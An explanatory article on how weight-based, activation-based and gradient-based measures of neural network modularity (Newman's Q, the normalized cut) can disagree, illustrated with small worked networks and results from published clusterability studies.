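# How weight-based, activation-based and gradient-based measures of neural network modularity disagree

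## What does a modularity score measure?

Researchers call a neural network modular if its units, the small processing elements it consists of, fall into groups that work largely on their own. A network that adds two handwritten digits might use one group of units for the left digit and another for the right, and combine their results only at the end. Such a network would be easier to study. Filan, Casper and colleagues argue in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) that people can inspect each module of a modular system separately and then combine what they learn.

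Researchers have no agreed way to measure modularity. The usual approach comes from network science, the study of graphs such as friendship networks and airline routes. Researchers turn the neural network into a graph, look for groups of tightly connected nodes, and compute a modularity score, which measures how cleanly the groups separate. The score depends on how they constructed the graph.

### Units, weights and gradients

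A feedforward network arranges its units in layers. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each unit in a later layer multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. Convolutional networks process images by applying the same small filters at every position. For these networks, "unit" here means a channel, which is all the outputs of one filter.

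The fixed function is most commonly the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Training uses gradients, which are collections of derivatives. Each derivative is the rate at which one quantity changes when another changes slightly.

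The running example is a very small network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden ReLU units, h1 and h2, and two outputs, y1 and y2. Units with the same index form a track. In both layers, the weight is 1 within a track and 0.5 across tracks, and there are no biases. The input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 produces h1 = 1, h2 = 0.5, y1 = 1.25 and y2 = 1. The derivative of h1 with respect to x2 is 0.5, the weight between them, when the sum that enters h1 is positive, and zero when the sum is negative, because the ReLU then outputs zero.

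### From a graph to a score

The procedure has four steps: choose the nodes, choose the edges, search for the best partition (an assignment of every unit to one cluster), and score it. Methods differ in the first two steps. For fully connected networks, Filan and colleagues use all units from input to output as nodes and draw edges only between adjacent layers. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) takes one hidden layer at a time and connects the units inside it. In the two-track network, the only edge under the second scheme is between h1 and h2, which the first scheme leaves unconnected.

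The most widely used score is Q, which Newman and Girvan proposed in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. Their starting point was the share of edges that fall inside clusters. On its own that share is useless, because a single cluster containing every node always achieves the maximum of 1. So they subtracted the share to be expected if edges ignored the clusters:

Q = Σ [ e(c) − a(c)² ], summed over all clusters c.

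Here e(c) is the share of all edge weight that lies inside cluster c, and a(c) is the sum of the edge weights at each unit in the cluster, divided by the same sum for the whole graph. Newman showed in *Analysis of weighted networks* that the formula, first stated for edges that are either present or absent, also applies unchanged to weighted edges. Q is zero when clusters hold only as much edge weight as expected by chance, and it cannot exceed 1. Newman and Girvan found values of about 0.3 to 0.7 in networks with strong communities. The network of a karate club that later split after a dispute scored about 0.4 when they divided it into two clusters.

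Filan and colleagues use a different score, the normalized cut or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ out(c) / vol(c), summed over all clusters c.

The numerator out(c) is the total weight of the edges leaving the cluster, and vol(c) is the total edge weight of its units, with edges inside the cluster counted twice. A low n-cut means the graph is modular. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) explains the n-cut in terms of a random walk, in which a walker moves from node to node and picks each edge with a probability proportional to its weight. Each term of the n-cut is the probability that a walker inside that cluster leaves it at the next step. If edge weights were unrelated to the clusters, these probabilities would add up to the number of clusters minus one, so n-cuts are comparable only between partitions with the same number of clusters. Filan and colleagues use twelve clusters in their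 main experiments.

In the two-track network, all six units are nodes, the weights are edges and the two tracks are clusters. Each layer has two edges of weight 1 and two of weight 0.5, so the total edge weight is 6, of which 4 lies inside the tracks. The inside share is 4/6, or 0.667. Each track has half of the units' total edge weights, so the expected share is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

Q = 0.667 − 0.5 = 0.167

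For the n-cut, edges of total weight 2 leave each track, and the units of each track have a total edge weight of 6.

n-cut = 2/6 + 2/6 = 0.667

If the cross-track weights were zero, Q would rise to 0.5, the maximum for two clusters, and the n-cut would fall to 0. If they were 1, the tracks would be indistinguishable, so Q would be 0 and the n-cut would be 1.

The example also exposes an oddity in what Q counts as chance. For any pair of units, the expected edge weight is the product of their two totals divided by the total for the graph. For x1 and h2 this gives 1.5 × 3 / 12 = 0.375, so even the weak cross-track edge of 0.5 is stronger than "chance". The reason is that the formula reserves a good deal of expected weight for pairs like h1 and h2, which a layered network cannot connect. Lange and colleagues raise a related doubt about similarity graphs. It is not obvious, they write, that a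 baseline designed for random connections suits groups of similar units, and they treat Q as no more than a proxy for modular design. (Filan and colleagues add a baseline of their own, by comparing each network with shuffled copies of itself.)

### Searching for the best partition

Six units allow only 203 partitions, so it is easy to check that the two tracks have the highest Q. A layer of 64 units, the size that Lange and colleagues mostly study, allows more than 10^60, too many to check one by one. Brandes, Delling and colleagues proved in *Maximizing Modularity is hard* that finding the maximum Q is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. *Network Clustering via Maximizing Modularity* (2016) strengthens the result by showing that, under the same condition, no such algorithm can guarantee even a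 fixed fraction of the maximum. Minimizing the n-cut is also NP-hard. Published scores for networks of realistic size therefore come from approximate searches, and a low score can mean that the search missed a better partition.

Spectral clustering is the standard approximation for the n-cut. It starts from the table of edge weights A and the diagonal matrix D of the units' total edge weights, and forms the matrix D⁻¹(D − A), called the normalized Laplacian. An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers, one per unit, that the matrix only scales by a constant, the eigenvalue. To find k clusters, the algorithm takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, uses them as k coordinates for each unit, and groups units whose coordinates are close together. If the graph consists of k disconnected pieces, the coordinates identify the pieces exactly. In the two-track network with k =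 2, the first eigenvector has the same value for every unit, so it does not distinguish the tracks, while the second is +1 on one track and −1 on the other. Its eigenvalue is 0.667, equal to the n-cut. The result is not always exact, because the method solves an easier problem, in which cluster membership can take any numerical value, and then rounds the answer. Von Luxburg stresses that the quality of the result is not guaranteed, and she attributes the method's popularity to its simple linear algebra.

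To maximize Q, Lange and colleagues adapt a similar eigenvector method from Newman to get an initial partition. They then reassign units one at a time at random, sometimes accepting a slightly lower Q to try to reach a higher one later. The search also determines the number of clusters, which is rarely above six for 64 units.

### What an edge means

Neither formula is specific to neural networks. Both take a table of non-negative numbers and treat a larger number as a closer tie. Newman warned that this assumption often fails, giving the example of Los Angeles and Tokyo, which have heavy air traffic between them but are neither close nor alike. To score a neural network, researchers have to choose which quantity represents closeness, and they have made three main choices.

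- A weight-based measure uses the sizes of the weights, so that two units are close if a strong connection joins them.
- An activation-based measure uses statistical associations between activations over a dataset, so that two units are close if they tend to rise and fall together, or in opposition.
- A gradient-based measure uses derivatives, so that two units are close if one is sensitive to the other, or if both react to the same inputs or affect the outputs or the loss in the same way.

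A graph can also combine weights and activations. *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) contrasts a static graph, whose edges are the absolute weights, with a graph that multiplies each weight by the activation passing along it for one input. The second graph changes with every input, although the network stays the same.

The table shows the two-track network's score under four definitions of modularity, always with the two tracks as the partition. The correlations are calculated assuming that the inputs are independent, equally variable and positive, so that no ReLU outputs zero.

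| What an edge records | Share inside tracks | Q | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| Derivative of a unit with respect to one in the layer before | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| Weight times activation, for x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 | 0.667 | 0.087 | 0.794 |
| Correlation between any two units | 0.481 | −0.019 | 1.039 |

The derivatives agree with the weights here only because every unit is active. In the third row, Q falls because the input drives mainly the first track, which leaves the clusters unbalanced. The input x1 = x2 = 1 would bring it back to 0.167. With correlations, the tracks score below zero, which is worse than a single cluster containing all six units. This is because each layer mixes some of one track into the other, and by the output y1 and y2 correlate at 0.98. So the network's wiring is mildly modular, but its activity is not, at least along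 the tracks.

Trained networks can show the opposite pattern, with a higher score from correlations than from weights. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time, to remember two independent bits. They divided the units into two equal groups in advance and penalized statistical dependence between the groups. Over 20 runs, Q for those groups averaged 0.299 with correlations as edges and 0.114 with weights as edges. The weight-based score was below 0.1 in half of the runs. The researchers examined one of these runs closely and found that the first group had lost most of its connections and the second was handling both bits.

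Tomoda and colleagues conclude that their networks are more modular in function than in structure. The gap between the two averages is weak support for this, because a correlation of 0.3 and a weight of 0.3 are not on a common scale. Comparing networks within each measure is more informative. On a second task, separating two mixed signals, they trained networks with and without L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights. The penalty raised the weight-based Q from 0.013 to 0.088 but left the correlation-based Q almost unchanged, at 0.375 compared with 0.380 without it, so whether L2 regularization makes these networks more modular depends on the measure.

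### Why claims about selection need a measure

Much of the interest in modularity concerns its causes, and the choice of edge can determine what a study concludes about them. *Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022) introduced a series of posts by a team that had begun work at that year's AI Safety Camp, a research programme. The team wanted to know how to measure modularity and which factors select for it in learned systems. The second question depends on the first, because showing that some pressure in training or evolution favours modular networks requires a score that rises when, and only when, groups of units work more independently.

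Studies of what makes networks modular use quite different scores. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012) reports that a cost on connections makes simulated evolution produce modular networks, with a Q of 0.35 in one test. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) attributes modularity to noise that grows with a unit's activation, and measures it from the eigenvalues of a Laplacian built from the weights. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) attributes it to penalties that push weights towards zero. Its score, M, is based on estimates of how much removing each weight would change the output on each of five tasks. M is high when a weight's influence is concentrated on few tasks, and calculating it does not involve partitioning the network. In the deepest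 of three blocks of weights, the median M at the end of training was 0.277 without a penalty and 0.883 with a fairly strong one.

All three results may be correct, but they do not all support the same claim. A cost on connections acts directly on the quantity that Q uses for its edges. A rise in Q means that the wiring has become more separate, but the computation may not have, and in the runs of Tomoda and colleagues the two often differed. M is closer to what the weights do, but it could be high in a network that has no separate groups of units because its task-specific weights are scattered across all of them. Some scores that take their edges from weights also change when the units are rescaled in a way that leaves the network's outputs exactly the same.

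## What do the weights alone reveal?

A weight-based score needs only the trained network. Filan and colleagues built one from the n-cut and applied it to image classifiers, from small fully connected networks to large convolutional ones.

### Turning weights into edges

In a fully connected network, the strength of the edge between two units is the absolute value of the weight between them. In a convolutional network, a small grid of weights, such as 3 × 3, links one channel to another. Filan and colleagues measure the strength of that edge with the grid's L1 norm, the sum of its entries' absolute values. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, gave similar results. They leave the image input and the final fully connected layers out of the graph.

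Many convolutional networks also use batch normalization, which divides a channel's values by their running standard deviation and multiplies them by a learned factor. Both steps change how strongly one channel affects the next, so Filan and colleagues scale the edges in the same way. The graph includes no biases or data.

Spectral clustering then divides the units into 12 clusters. Tests on 40 pruned networks led to similar conclusions with 4, 7 and 10 clusters, but with 2 clusters none of the networks looked unusually modular. This is probably because the two clusters were just the early and late layers. In a network with five equally heavy layers of weights, cutting through the middle one gives an n-cut of 0.4 however the weights are arranged. The networks in this test had five layers of weights and average n-cuts between 0.31 and 0.33.

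### Absolute and relative clusterability

Filan and colleagues call a network absolutely clusterable if its n-cut is low. A low n-cut can result from the sizes of the weights alone, because a graph with few strong edges is easier to cut than one with many equal edges. The researchers therefore also compare the network with 50 copies whose weights are shuffled within each layer, which preserves the weights' sizes but destroys their arrangement. They call the network relatively clusterable if its n-cut is lower than those of the shuffled copies.

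The difference matters most for pruning, which removes the smallest weights during training. When Filan and colleagues pruned 90% of the weights in unregularized networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the average n-cut fell from 10.02 to 8.88. The average for the shuffled copies also fell, from 10.17 to 9.18, so most of the apparent gain in modularity came from having fewer edges. The remaining gap of 0.30 is small, but all five networks scored lower than all of their copies. The gap also remained in a stricter test that shuffled only the non-zero weights.

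For six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they used 100 shuffled copies each.

| Network | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffled copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 | 5.0% |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 1.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 1.1% |

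All six networks were more clusterable than nearly all of their copies, with p-values of 0.01 or 0.02, but the effects are modest. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a cluster's edge weight that leads out of the cluster. This share is 65% for VGG-16 and 68% for its copies. Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut, but so do its copies, which suggests that the low value comes from the architecture and not from what the network learned. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, described its small trained networks as "still rather monolithic" in absolute terms, which also fits VGG-16.

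### Does the score follow the task?

If clusterability reflects separate computation, it should be higher for tasks with separate parts. Filan and colleagues tested this with "halves" datasets, in which each image shows two narrowed MNIST digits side by side. In one version the digits are independent and the label is the last digit of their sum, so a network could handle the halves separately. In the control version both halves show the same digit, and the label is that digit. They made the same pair of datasets from Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in numbered classes.

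| Dataset, after pruning | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffled copies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, sum of halves | 8.460 | 9.181 | 0.721 |
| Digits, same class | 8.923 | 9.036 | 0.113 |
| Clothing, sum of halves | 8.637 | 9.046 | 0.409 |
| Clothing, same class | 8.447 | 8.800 | 0.353 |

The digit results support the hypothesis well, but the clothing results hardly do. With clothing, the gap is only slightly larger for the sum, and the n-cut itself is higher. The clothing networks also learned the sum less well, with 72% test accuracy compared with 94% for digits. Even for digits, a low n-cut does not show that the clusters match the two halves.

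The gap was larger when networks had to compute 512 polynomials. Because the polynomials were all sums of the same few terms, a network could compute each term once and reuse it. After pruning, the average n-cut was 8.01, compared with 9.30 for the shuffled copies. But training on two unrelated kinds of image, digits and sets of vertical lines to be counted, did not make networks more clusterable than training on the lines alone. Filan and colleagues had expected it to, on the theory that different regions of a network handle different kinds of input.

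They also trained networks on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels. The networks could not learn the labels, and their n-cut before pruning averaged 10.29, within the range of 10.2 to 10.4 for untrained networks. After pruning, they scored the same as their shuffled copies. So training does not automatically produce clusterability. With only 3,000 random images, however, the networks memorized every label, and their n-cut after pruning was 8.75, lower than the 9.15 for their shuffled copies.

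That gap of 0.41 is larger than the 0.30 for real digits. Filan and colleagues conclude that modularity is a by-product of learning or memorization. The result also makes the score harder to interpret. Random labels contain no subtasks, so a network can evidently become relatively clusterable without dividing a problem into meaningful parts.

### Small groups that distort the n-cut

Some networks trained with L2 regularization had n-cuts near zero because small groups of units had become almost disconnected from the rest, and the algorithm had returned these groups as clusters. The networks were not made of 12 clean modules. Filan and colleagues retrained such networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero.

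The two-track network shows how this happens. Suppose it gains a third input, x3, and a third hidden unit, h3, with a weight of 0.001 between them and no connection to anything else. The outputs do not change, but the two-cluster division with the lowest n-cut now puts x3 and h3 on one side and the original six units on the other. No edge crosses between the clusters, so the n-cut falls from 0.667 to 0. The n-cut divides by each cluster's own edge weight, so a tiny group counts as much as a large one. This problem barely affects Q, which is only 0.0003 for the same division and still 0.167 for the one that separates the tracks.

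Shuffled copies can contain small isolated groups too, which may explain an odd result. A VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, had an average n-cut of 8.19 without regularization or pruning, while its shuffled copies averaged 3.82. Taken literally, training had made the network far less modular than chance. (With dropout and pruning, the comparison went the other way.)

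### Grouping units by whom they connect to

Units in the same layer never connect directly, so the n-cut can group them only through units in other layers. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017) address this problem in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* by grouping units in the same layer that have similar connections to the layers before and after it.

Watanabe and colleagues first treat two units as connected only if the absolute weight between them reaches a threshold. Each community then has two sets of probabilities, one for receiving connections from each unit in the previous layer and one for sending connections to each unit in the next. An algorithm alternates between estimating these probabilities and assigning units to the communities that fit them best. To calculate Q, they build another graph, in which the weight of the edge between two units is the number of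 units that both connect to.

The choice of threshold can change the result. In the two-track network, a threshold of 0.3 keeps every connection, so h1 and h2 have identical patterns and belong to one community. A threshold of 0.6 removes the cross-track connections, and h1 and h2 have no connections in common. Watanabe and colleagues used both values in their experiments.

The method was tested on a single network trained on merged data generated by three independent networks, and it recovered the three parts. When connections were added between the parts of the generating networks, the method still separated them almost correctly until there were about eight bundles of added connections.

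They also tested whether Q predicts a network's error on new data. Over 300 training runs on independent parts, the correlation between Q and this error was −0.58 at one setting, so more modular networks tended to make smaller errors. With a stronger penalty on weights, the correlation was −0.43 at a threshold of 0.3 and 0.04 at a threshold of 0.6. For real statistics on Japanese municipalities, it was −0.03. Q therefore seems to predict error only for some tasks and settings, and is not a general indicator of a well-trained network.

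### What the sizes of weights cannot show

A unit that never fires still has edges in the weight graph. In the two-track network, let both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and give h2 a bias of −2. The weighted sum entering h2 is at most 1.5, so its ReLU always outputs zero. All information passes through h1, and y2 is always half of y1. The network no longer has two tracks, but its graph is unchanged. Deleting h2 would not change any output, yet it would lower Q for the tracks from 0.167 to −0.056. The weights overstate modularity in this example, but they can also understate it if a unit that never fires is the only link between two otherwise separate groups.

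Absolute values also discard signs, so two strong paths that cancel each other look like a strong connection. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses a version of Q that keeps both sign and direction. It measures how much the positive weight inside clusters exceeds chance, then subtracts the corresponding excess for negative weight. The table shows both versions of Q for four networks with identical absolute weights. The formulas for y1 assume that inputs are between 0 and 1 and keep the hidden units active, except where the bias switches h2 off.

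| Two-track network | y1 | Q, absolute weights | Q, signed and directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.25 x1 + x2 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| h2 switched off by its bias | x1 + 0.5 x2 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Cross-track weights negative in the second layer | 0.75 x1 | 0.167 | 0.8 |
| Cross-track weights negative in both layers | 1.25 x1 − x2 | 0.167 | 1.0 |

In the third network, the second layer exactly undoes the mixing of the first, so each output depends on only one input. The signed score rises accordingly, but it is highest for the fourth network, where x2 affects y1 as strongly as in the original. It counts a negative connection between clusters as evidence of separation, even though a unit that inhibits another still influences it. Neither version of the score depends on the bias.

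This kind of cancellation may well be common. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* notes that networks can solve a separable task in many more ways by mixing the inputs and later unmixing them than by keeping them apart. Its networks learned four independent functions of four inputs, but their weights showed four clear clusters only with activation-dependent noise.

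Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, found something similar with logic functions. Two of the four outputs depended on one pair of inputs, and the other two depended on the other pair. To measure how strongly each input was connected to each output, they multiplied the absolute weights along every path between the two and added up the products. With one hidden layer, these sums were significantly larger for the inputs an output depended on than for the other inputs. With two or three hidden layers they were not, although the networks had learned the functions perfectly. Repeated pruning and retraining made the separation between the two halves of the task visible. This method is useful for discovering a task's structure, but it describes the pruned network, which may work differently from the original.

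### The case for leaving data out

Independence from data is also the main advantage of weight-based measures. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* emphasizes that researchers can analyze its score without reference to any particular distribution of inputs. They do not have to choose a dataset, so two groups that score the same network cannot disagree because they chose different ones. Two fully separate tracks would keep their Q of 0.5 even if x1 and x2 always rose and fell together, whereas correlations between activations would wrongly suggest that the tracks interact.

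The objection that h2 never fires also holds only for some inputs. With a bias of −2, h2 is inactive for inputs up to 1, but x1 = 1 and x2 = 2 would activate it. Whether its edges are used depends on which inputs the network will encounter, and a graph of the weights at least includes connections that a test dataset doesn't use.

Correlations in the test data don't affect a weight-based score, but correlations in the training data still can. Watanabe and colleagues repeated their experiment with increasingly correlated inputs, and the correlation between Q and error went from −0.58 for independent inputs to −0.33, −0.01 and finally 0.14. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, a network can use either one, so it may perform well without keeping their connections separate.

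### Weight-based studies since 2025

Recent work gives little reason to expect clean modules in ordinary networks. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) applied spectral clustering to pre-trained models and found the clusters "highly enmeshed". This fits the ImageNet results, since a network can be slightly more clusterable than its shuffled copies and still be heavily interconnected. To reduce this enmeshment, they added a training penalty on interaction between clusters. Networks trained with the penalty formed smaller circuits, but according to one version of their abstract, the clusters did not specialize more in particular tasks.

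Researchers have also extended weight-based graphs to language models. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) reports that positive modularity appears during training in the weight matrices of a new kind of language model. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, mapped seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, the components of different layers communicate through a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Each component reads from certain directions in the stream and writes to others. Wang weights the edge between two units by the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction one writes to and the direction the other reads from. This weight is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

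This definition allows an exact baseline without shuffling. In GPT-2 small, random directions would produce about 14 pairs of units with a cosine of at least 0.2. The trained model has 140,927 such pairs, a tiny fraction of the more than 600 million total. Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 also tend to be active together on ordinary text, with a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

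Wang then grouped the model's 144 attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five heads already known to help the model copy repeated sequences. Fixing the outputs of that community at their average values removed 94.7% of the model's advantage on repeated text. Fixing only the five known heads removed 60.8%, and fixing random sets of heads, matched to the community for size and layer, removed a median of 1.9%. This is much better evidence of a working module than an n-cut below that of shuffled copies, but it concerns a single community, which Wang chose because its function was already known.

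Wang describes the map as one of potential connectivity. It does not show whether two components communicate on a given input. For that reason, other large studies do not use weights as edges. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups of units in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They connected units that gradients identified as important for the same predictions, which required running the model on ten million prompts.

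## What do correlated activations reveal?

An activation-based graph leaves out some connections that a weight graph overstates. For example, a unit whose output never changes normally has no edges, however large its weights are. But an activation-based graph can also connect two units that vary together over a dataset even though neither affects the other.

### Four kinds of edge

Lange and colleagues begin with absolute covariance. For units i and j and a dataset of K inputs, the edge is

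cov(i, j) = | Σ (hᵢ − mean of hᵢ)(hⱼ − mean of hⱼ) | / (K − 1), summed over all inputs.

Each product is positive when both activations are on the same side of their averages and negative when they are on opposite sides. Units whose activations vary widely get large edges, so a few of them can dominate the graph. To prevent this, Lange and colleagues also try dividing by the two units' standard deviations, which gives the absolute Pearson correlation, a number between 0 and 1. *Connectome-Guided Automatic Learning Rates for Deep Networks* (2025) uses the same edge, following a convention from neuroscience.

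Pearson correlation measures how closely a straight line fits the relationship between two units' activations. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, saw no particular reason to expect linear relationships in a nonlinear network, so they used the squared Spearman correlation, which replaces each activation with its rank. If one unit's activations are 1, 2 and 3 and another's are 1, 10 and 100, the Pearson correlation is 0.90 and the Spearman correlation is 1. They also used each unit's value before the ReLU, because they expected the size of a negative value to carry information that the ReLU would erase.

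Correlations between values from before the ReLU don't show whether a unit ever fires. In the earlier example, a bias of −2 keeps h2 from ever firing, so Lange and colleagues would set it aside as unused. But its value before the ReLU still varies with the inputs and correlates with h1 at 0.8, just as it would without the bias.

Mutual information is more general. It measures how many bits of information one unit's activation provides about another's:

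I(B; C) = Σ P(b, c) log₂ [ P(b, c) / (P(b) P(c)) ], summed over all pairs of values b and c.

The mutual information between two units is zero only if they are statistically independent. Suppose one unit's value before the ReLU is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and another unit computes its absolute value. Both kinds of correlation are zero, but the mutual information is 0.92 bits. Mutual information is harder to estimate than correlation because researchers usually have to sort continuous activations into bins, and the result depends on the bins.

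| Edge | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute covariance | Size of the shared variation | Sign |
| Absolute correlation | Closeness to a straight-line relationship | Sign, and how much each unit varies |
| Squared Spearman correlation before the ReLU | Closeness to a steadily rising or falling relationship | Sign, sizes of activations, and whether the unit fires |
| Mutual information | Dependence of any shape | Sign and shape of the relationship |

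None of the four shows which unit influences the other, and all of them can link units that have no weight between them. In the original two-track network, h1 and h2 correlate at 0.8 because both receive x1 and x2. x2 and h1 are directly connected but correlate at only 0.45.

### Separate computations that look like one module

Suppose a network counts the ducks and the shadows in photographs, using a separate set of units for each count. If ducks cast many of the shadows, the two counts are correlated, and so are the activations of the units that compute them. An activation-based graph then has strong edges between the two sets, even though they exchange no information.

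The two-track network shows how strong the effect can be. Set its cross-track weights to zero, and let x1 be the number of ducks and x2 the number of shadows. Correlations within a track are now 1, and every correlation between the tracks equals r, the correlation between the two inputs. Six pairs of units lie within tracks and nine lie across them, so with absolute correlations as edges, the score for the two tracks is

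Q = 6 / (6 + 9r) − 0.5

The table gives the result for four datasets, assuming that any shadows not cast by ducks are independent of the number of ducks.

| Dataset | r | Q from weights | Q from correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ducks cast no shadows | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every duck casts one, and the count of other shadows has three times the variance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.071 |
| Every duck casts one, and the count of other shadows has the same variance | 0.707 | 0.5 | −0.015 |
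| Only ducks cast shadows | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

When r is above 2/3, the best partition is a single cluster of all six units, so even a perfect search would miss the two tracks. Squaring the correlations raises this limit to 0.82. For the third dataset, researchers would therefore find one module with absolute correlations and two with squared ones.

This is a failure only if the score is meant to show how the network computes its answers, and it is not evidence of that. Lange and colleagues use covariance to test whether hidden units fall into statistically independent groups, and on the last three datasets the units do not.

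### Dependence without correlation

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose units a and b feed a third unit, c, with weights of 1 and −1, so that c = a − b, and the dataset has four inputs.

| Input | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The correlation between c and a is 0.89, but the correlation between c and b is exactly zero, because a is on average 1 higher when b is 1, which cancels the effect of the negative weight. The mutual information between c and b is also zero, since c is equally likely to be 1 or 3 whatever b is. Yet c depends on b, and deleting the connection between them would change c on half of the inputs. Exact cancellation should be rare in real networks, but partial cancellation would still make an edge too weak.

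Any measure that compares units in pairs can also miss dependence between groups of units. Lange and colleagues point out that groups can depend on each other even if every pair of units is independent. For example, suppose two units are each active half of the time, independently, and a third is active when exactly one of them is. Every pair is independent, but any two of the units determine the third.

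### How the score depends on the dataset

An activation-based score therefore describes a network and a dataset together. Lange and colleagues define similarity in terms of both. They also found that training had little effect on the number of clusters, and suggest that this number, two to six, reflects MNIST more than what the networks learned. That is plausible, but they used no other dataset, so the architecture could also be responsible.

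In language models, the correlation graph can vary with the input. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a separate graph for each of about 10,000 texts per model, based on how units varied together from one token (a word or part of a word) to the next. They then trained simple predictors to estimate from each graph how well the model had predicted the text. For three small models, these estimates explained 85% to 91% of the variation in how well the model predicted new texts, compared with 39% to 43% for estimates from the activations themselves. The graph must therefore change systematically from text to text. Zheng and colleagues also report a core of connections that stays stable across texts. They did not compute modularity scores.

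Researchers could reduce the problem by choosing data in which the relevant features are unrelated, such as photographs of ducks under cloud cover. They would need to know the features in advance. The chosen inputs may also differ from the training data, and the network could behave differently on them.

### Why holding the input fixed does not help

Another possible remedy is to subtract the association that the input explains. Ducks and shadows correlate because of what the photographs contain, so perhaps only the association that remains for a given photograph reflects communication. For mutual information, this means calculating I(B; C | A), the information that B and C share once the input A is known.

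But in a network without built-in randomness, the input determines every activation. If x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the original two-track network always has h1 = 1 and y1 = 1.25. Neither value can vary, so neither provides information about the other, and I(B; C | A) is zero for every pair of units. This removes both the false tie between ducks and shadows and the real one between h1 and y1. Fixing only part of the input would leave some variation, but researchers would need to know which part the two computations share.

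One solution is to change a unit's activation artificially. *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2018) replaces each input in turn with its average and measures how much every hidden unit changes, then replaces each hidden unit with its average and measures how much every output changes. The method groups units with similar effects into communities, even if they are in different layers. In a test on data from three independent networks, the method separated the three tasks.

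Their approach handles both small examples correctly. Replacing the number of shadows with its average changes nothing in the duck track. If a and b are inputs, replacing b with its average of 0.5 changes c by 0.5 every time, although b and c have zero correlation. However, the method does not show whether an effect is positive or negative, and researchers have to choose the number of communities themselves.

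*Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (Watanabe, 2018) replaced these effects with correlations to recover the sign. The method lists each hidden unit's correlations with every input and output, then merges units with similar lists step by step into larger clusters. It treats two units with exactly opposite lists as the same. In a network trained on MNIST, one cluster correlated positively with the output for 6 and negatively with the output for 7. But correlations bring back both errors. The duck units would again appear to respond to shadows, and c would appear not to respond to b.

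Lange and colleagues describe both methods as using correlations between hidden units. In fact, neither compares hidden units with each other directly.

### Weights and correlations in the same networks

Aswani and Sethi (2020), in *Activation Functions*, compared weight-based and activation-based scores. They were concerned that a large weight from a rarely active unit could distort the n-cut, so they recalculated it after replacing each weight with the Spearman correlation between the activations of the two units it connects. They trained eight networks, each with four hidden layers of 256 units. Four networks used ReLU and the other four used the sigmoid, a smooth function with outputs between 0 and 1. Four of the eight also used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. The table shows the n-cut for four clusters.

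| Dataset and function | Weights, no dropout | Weights, dropout | Correlations, no dropout | Correlations, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 2.37 | 2.19 | 2.23 | 2.07 |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 2.10 | 2.13 | 1.97 | 1.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ReLU | 2.13 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 2.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST, sigmoid | 1.95 | 1.90 | 1.84 | 1.65 |

The sigmoid networks score as more modular on both measures in all four comparisons. Aswani and Sethi also conclude that dropout lowers the n-cut, but it doesn't for the sigmoid network on MNIST when measured with weights, or for the ReLU network on Fashion-MNIST when measured with correlations. These differences are small, and with only one network per setting and no shuffled copies, they could easily be noise.

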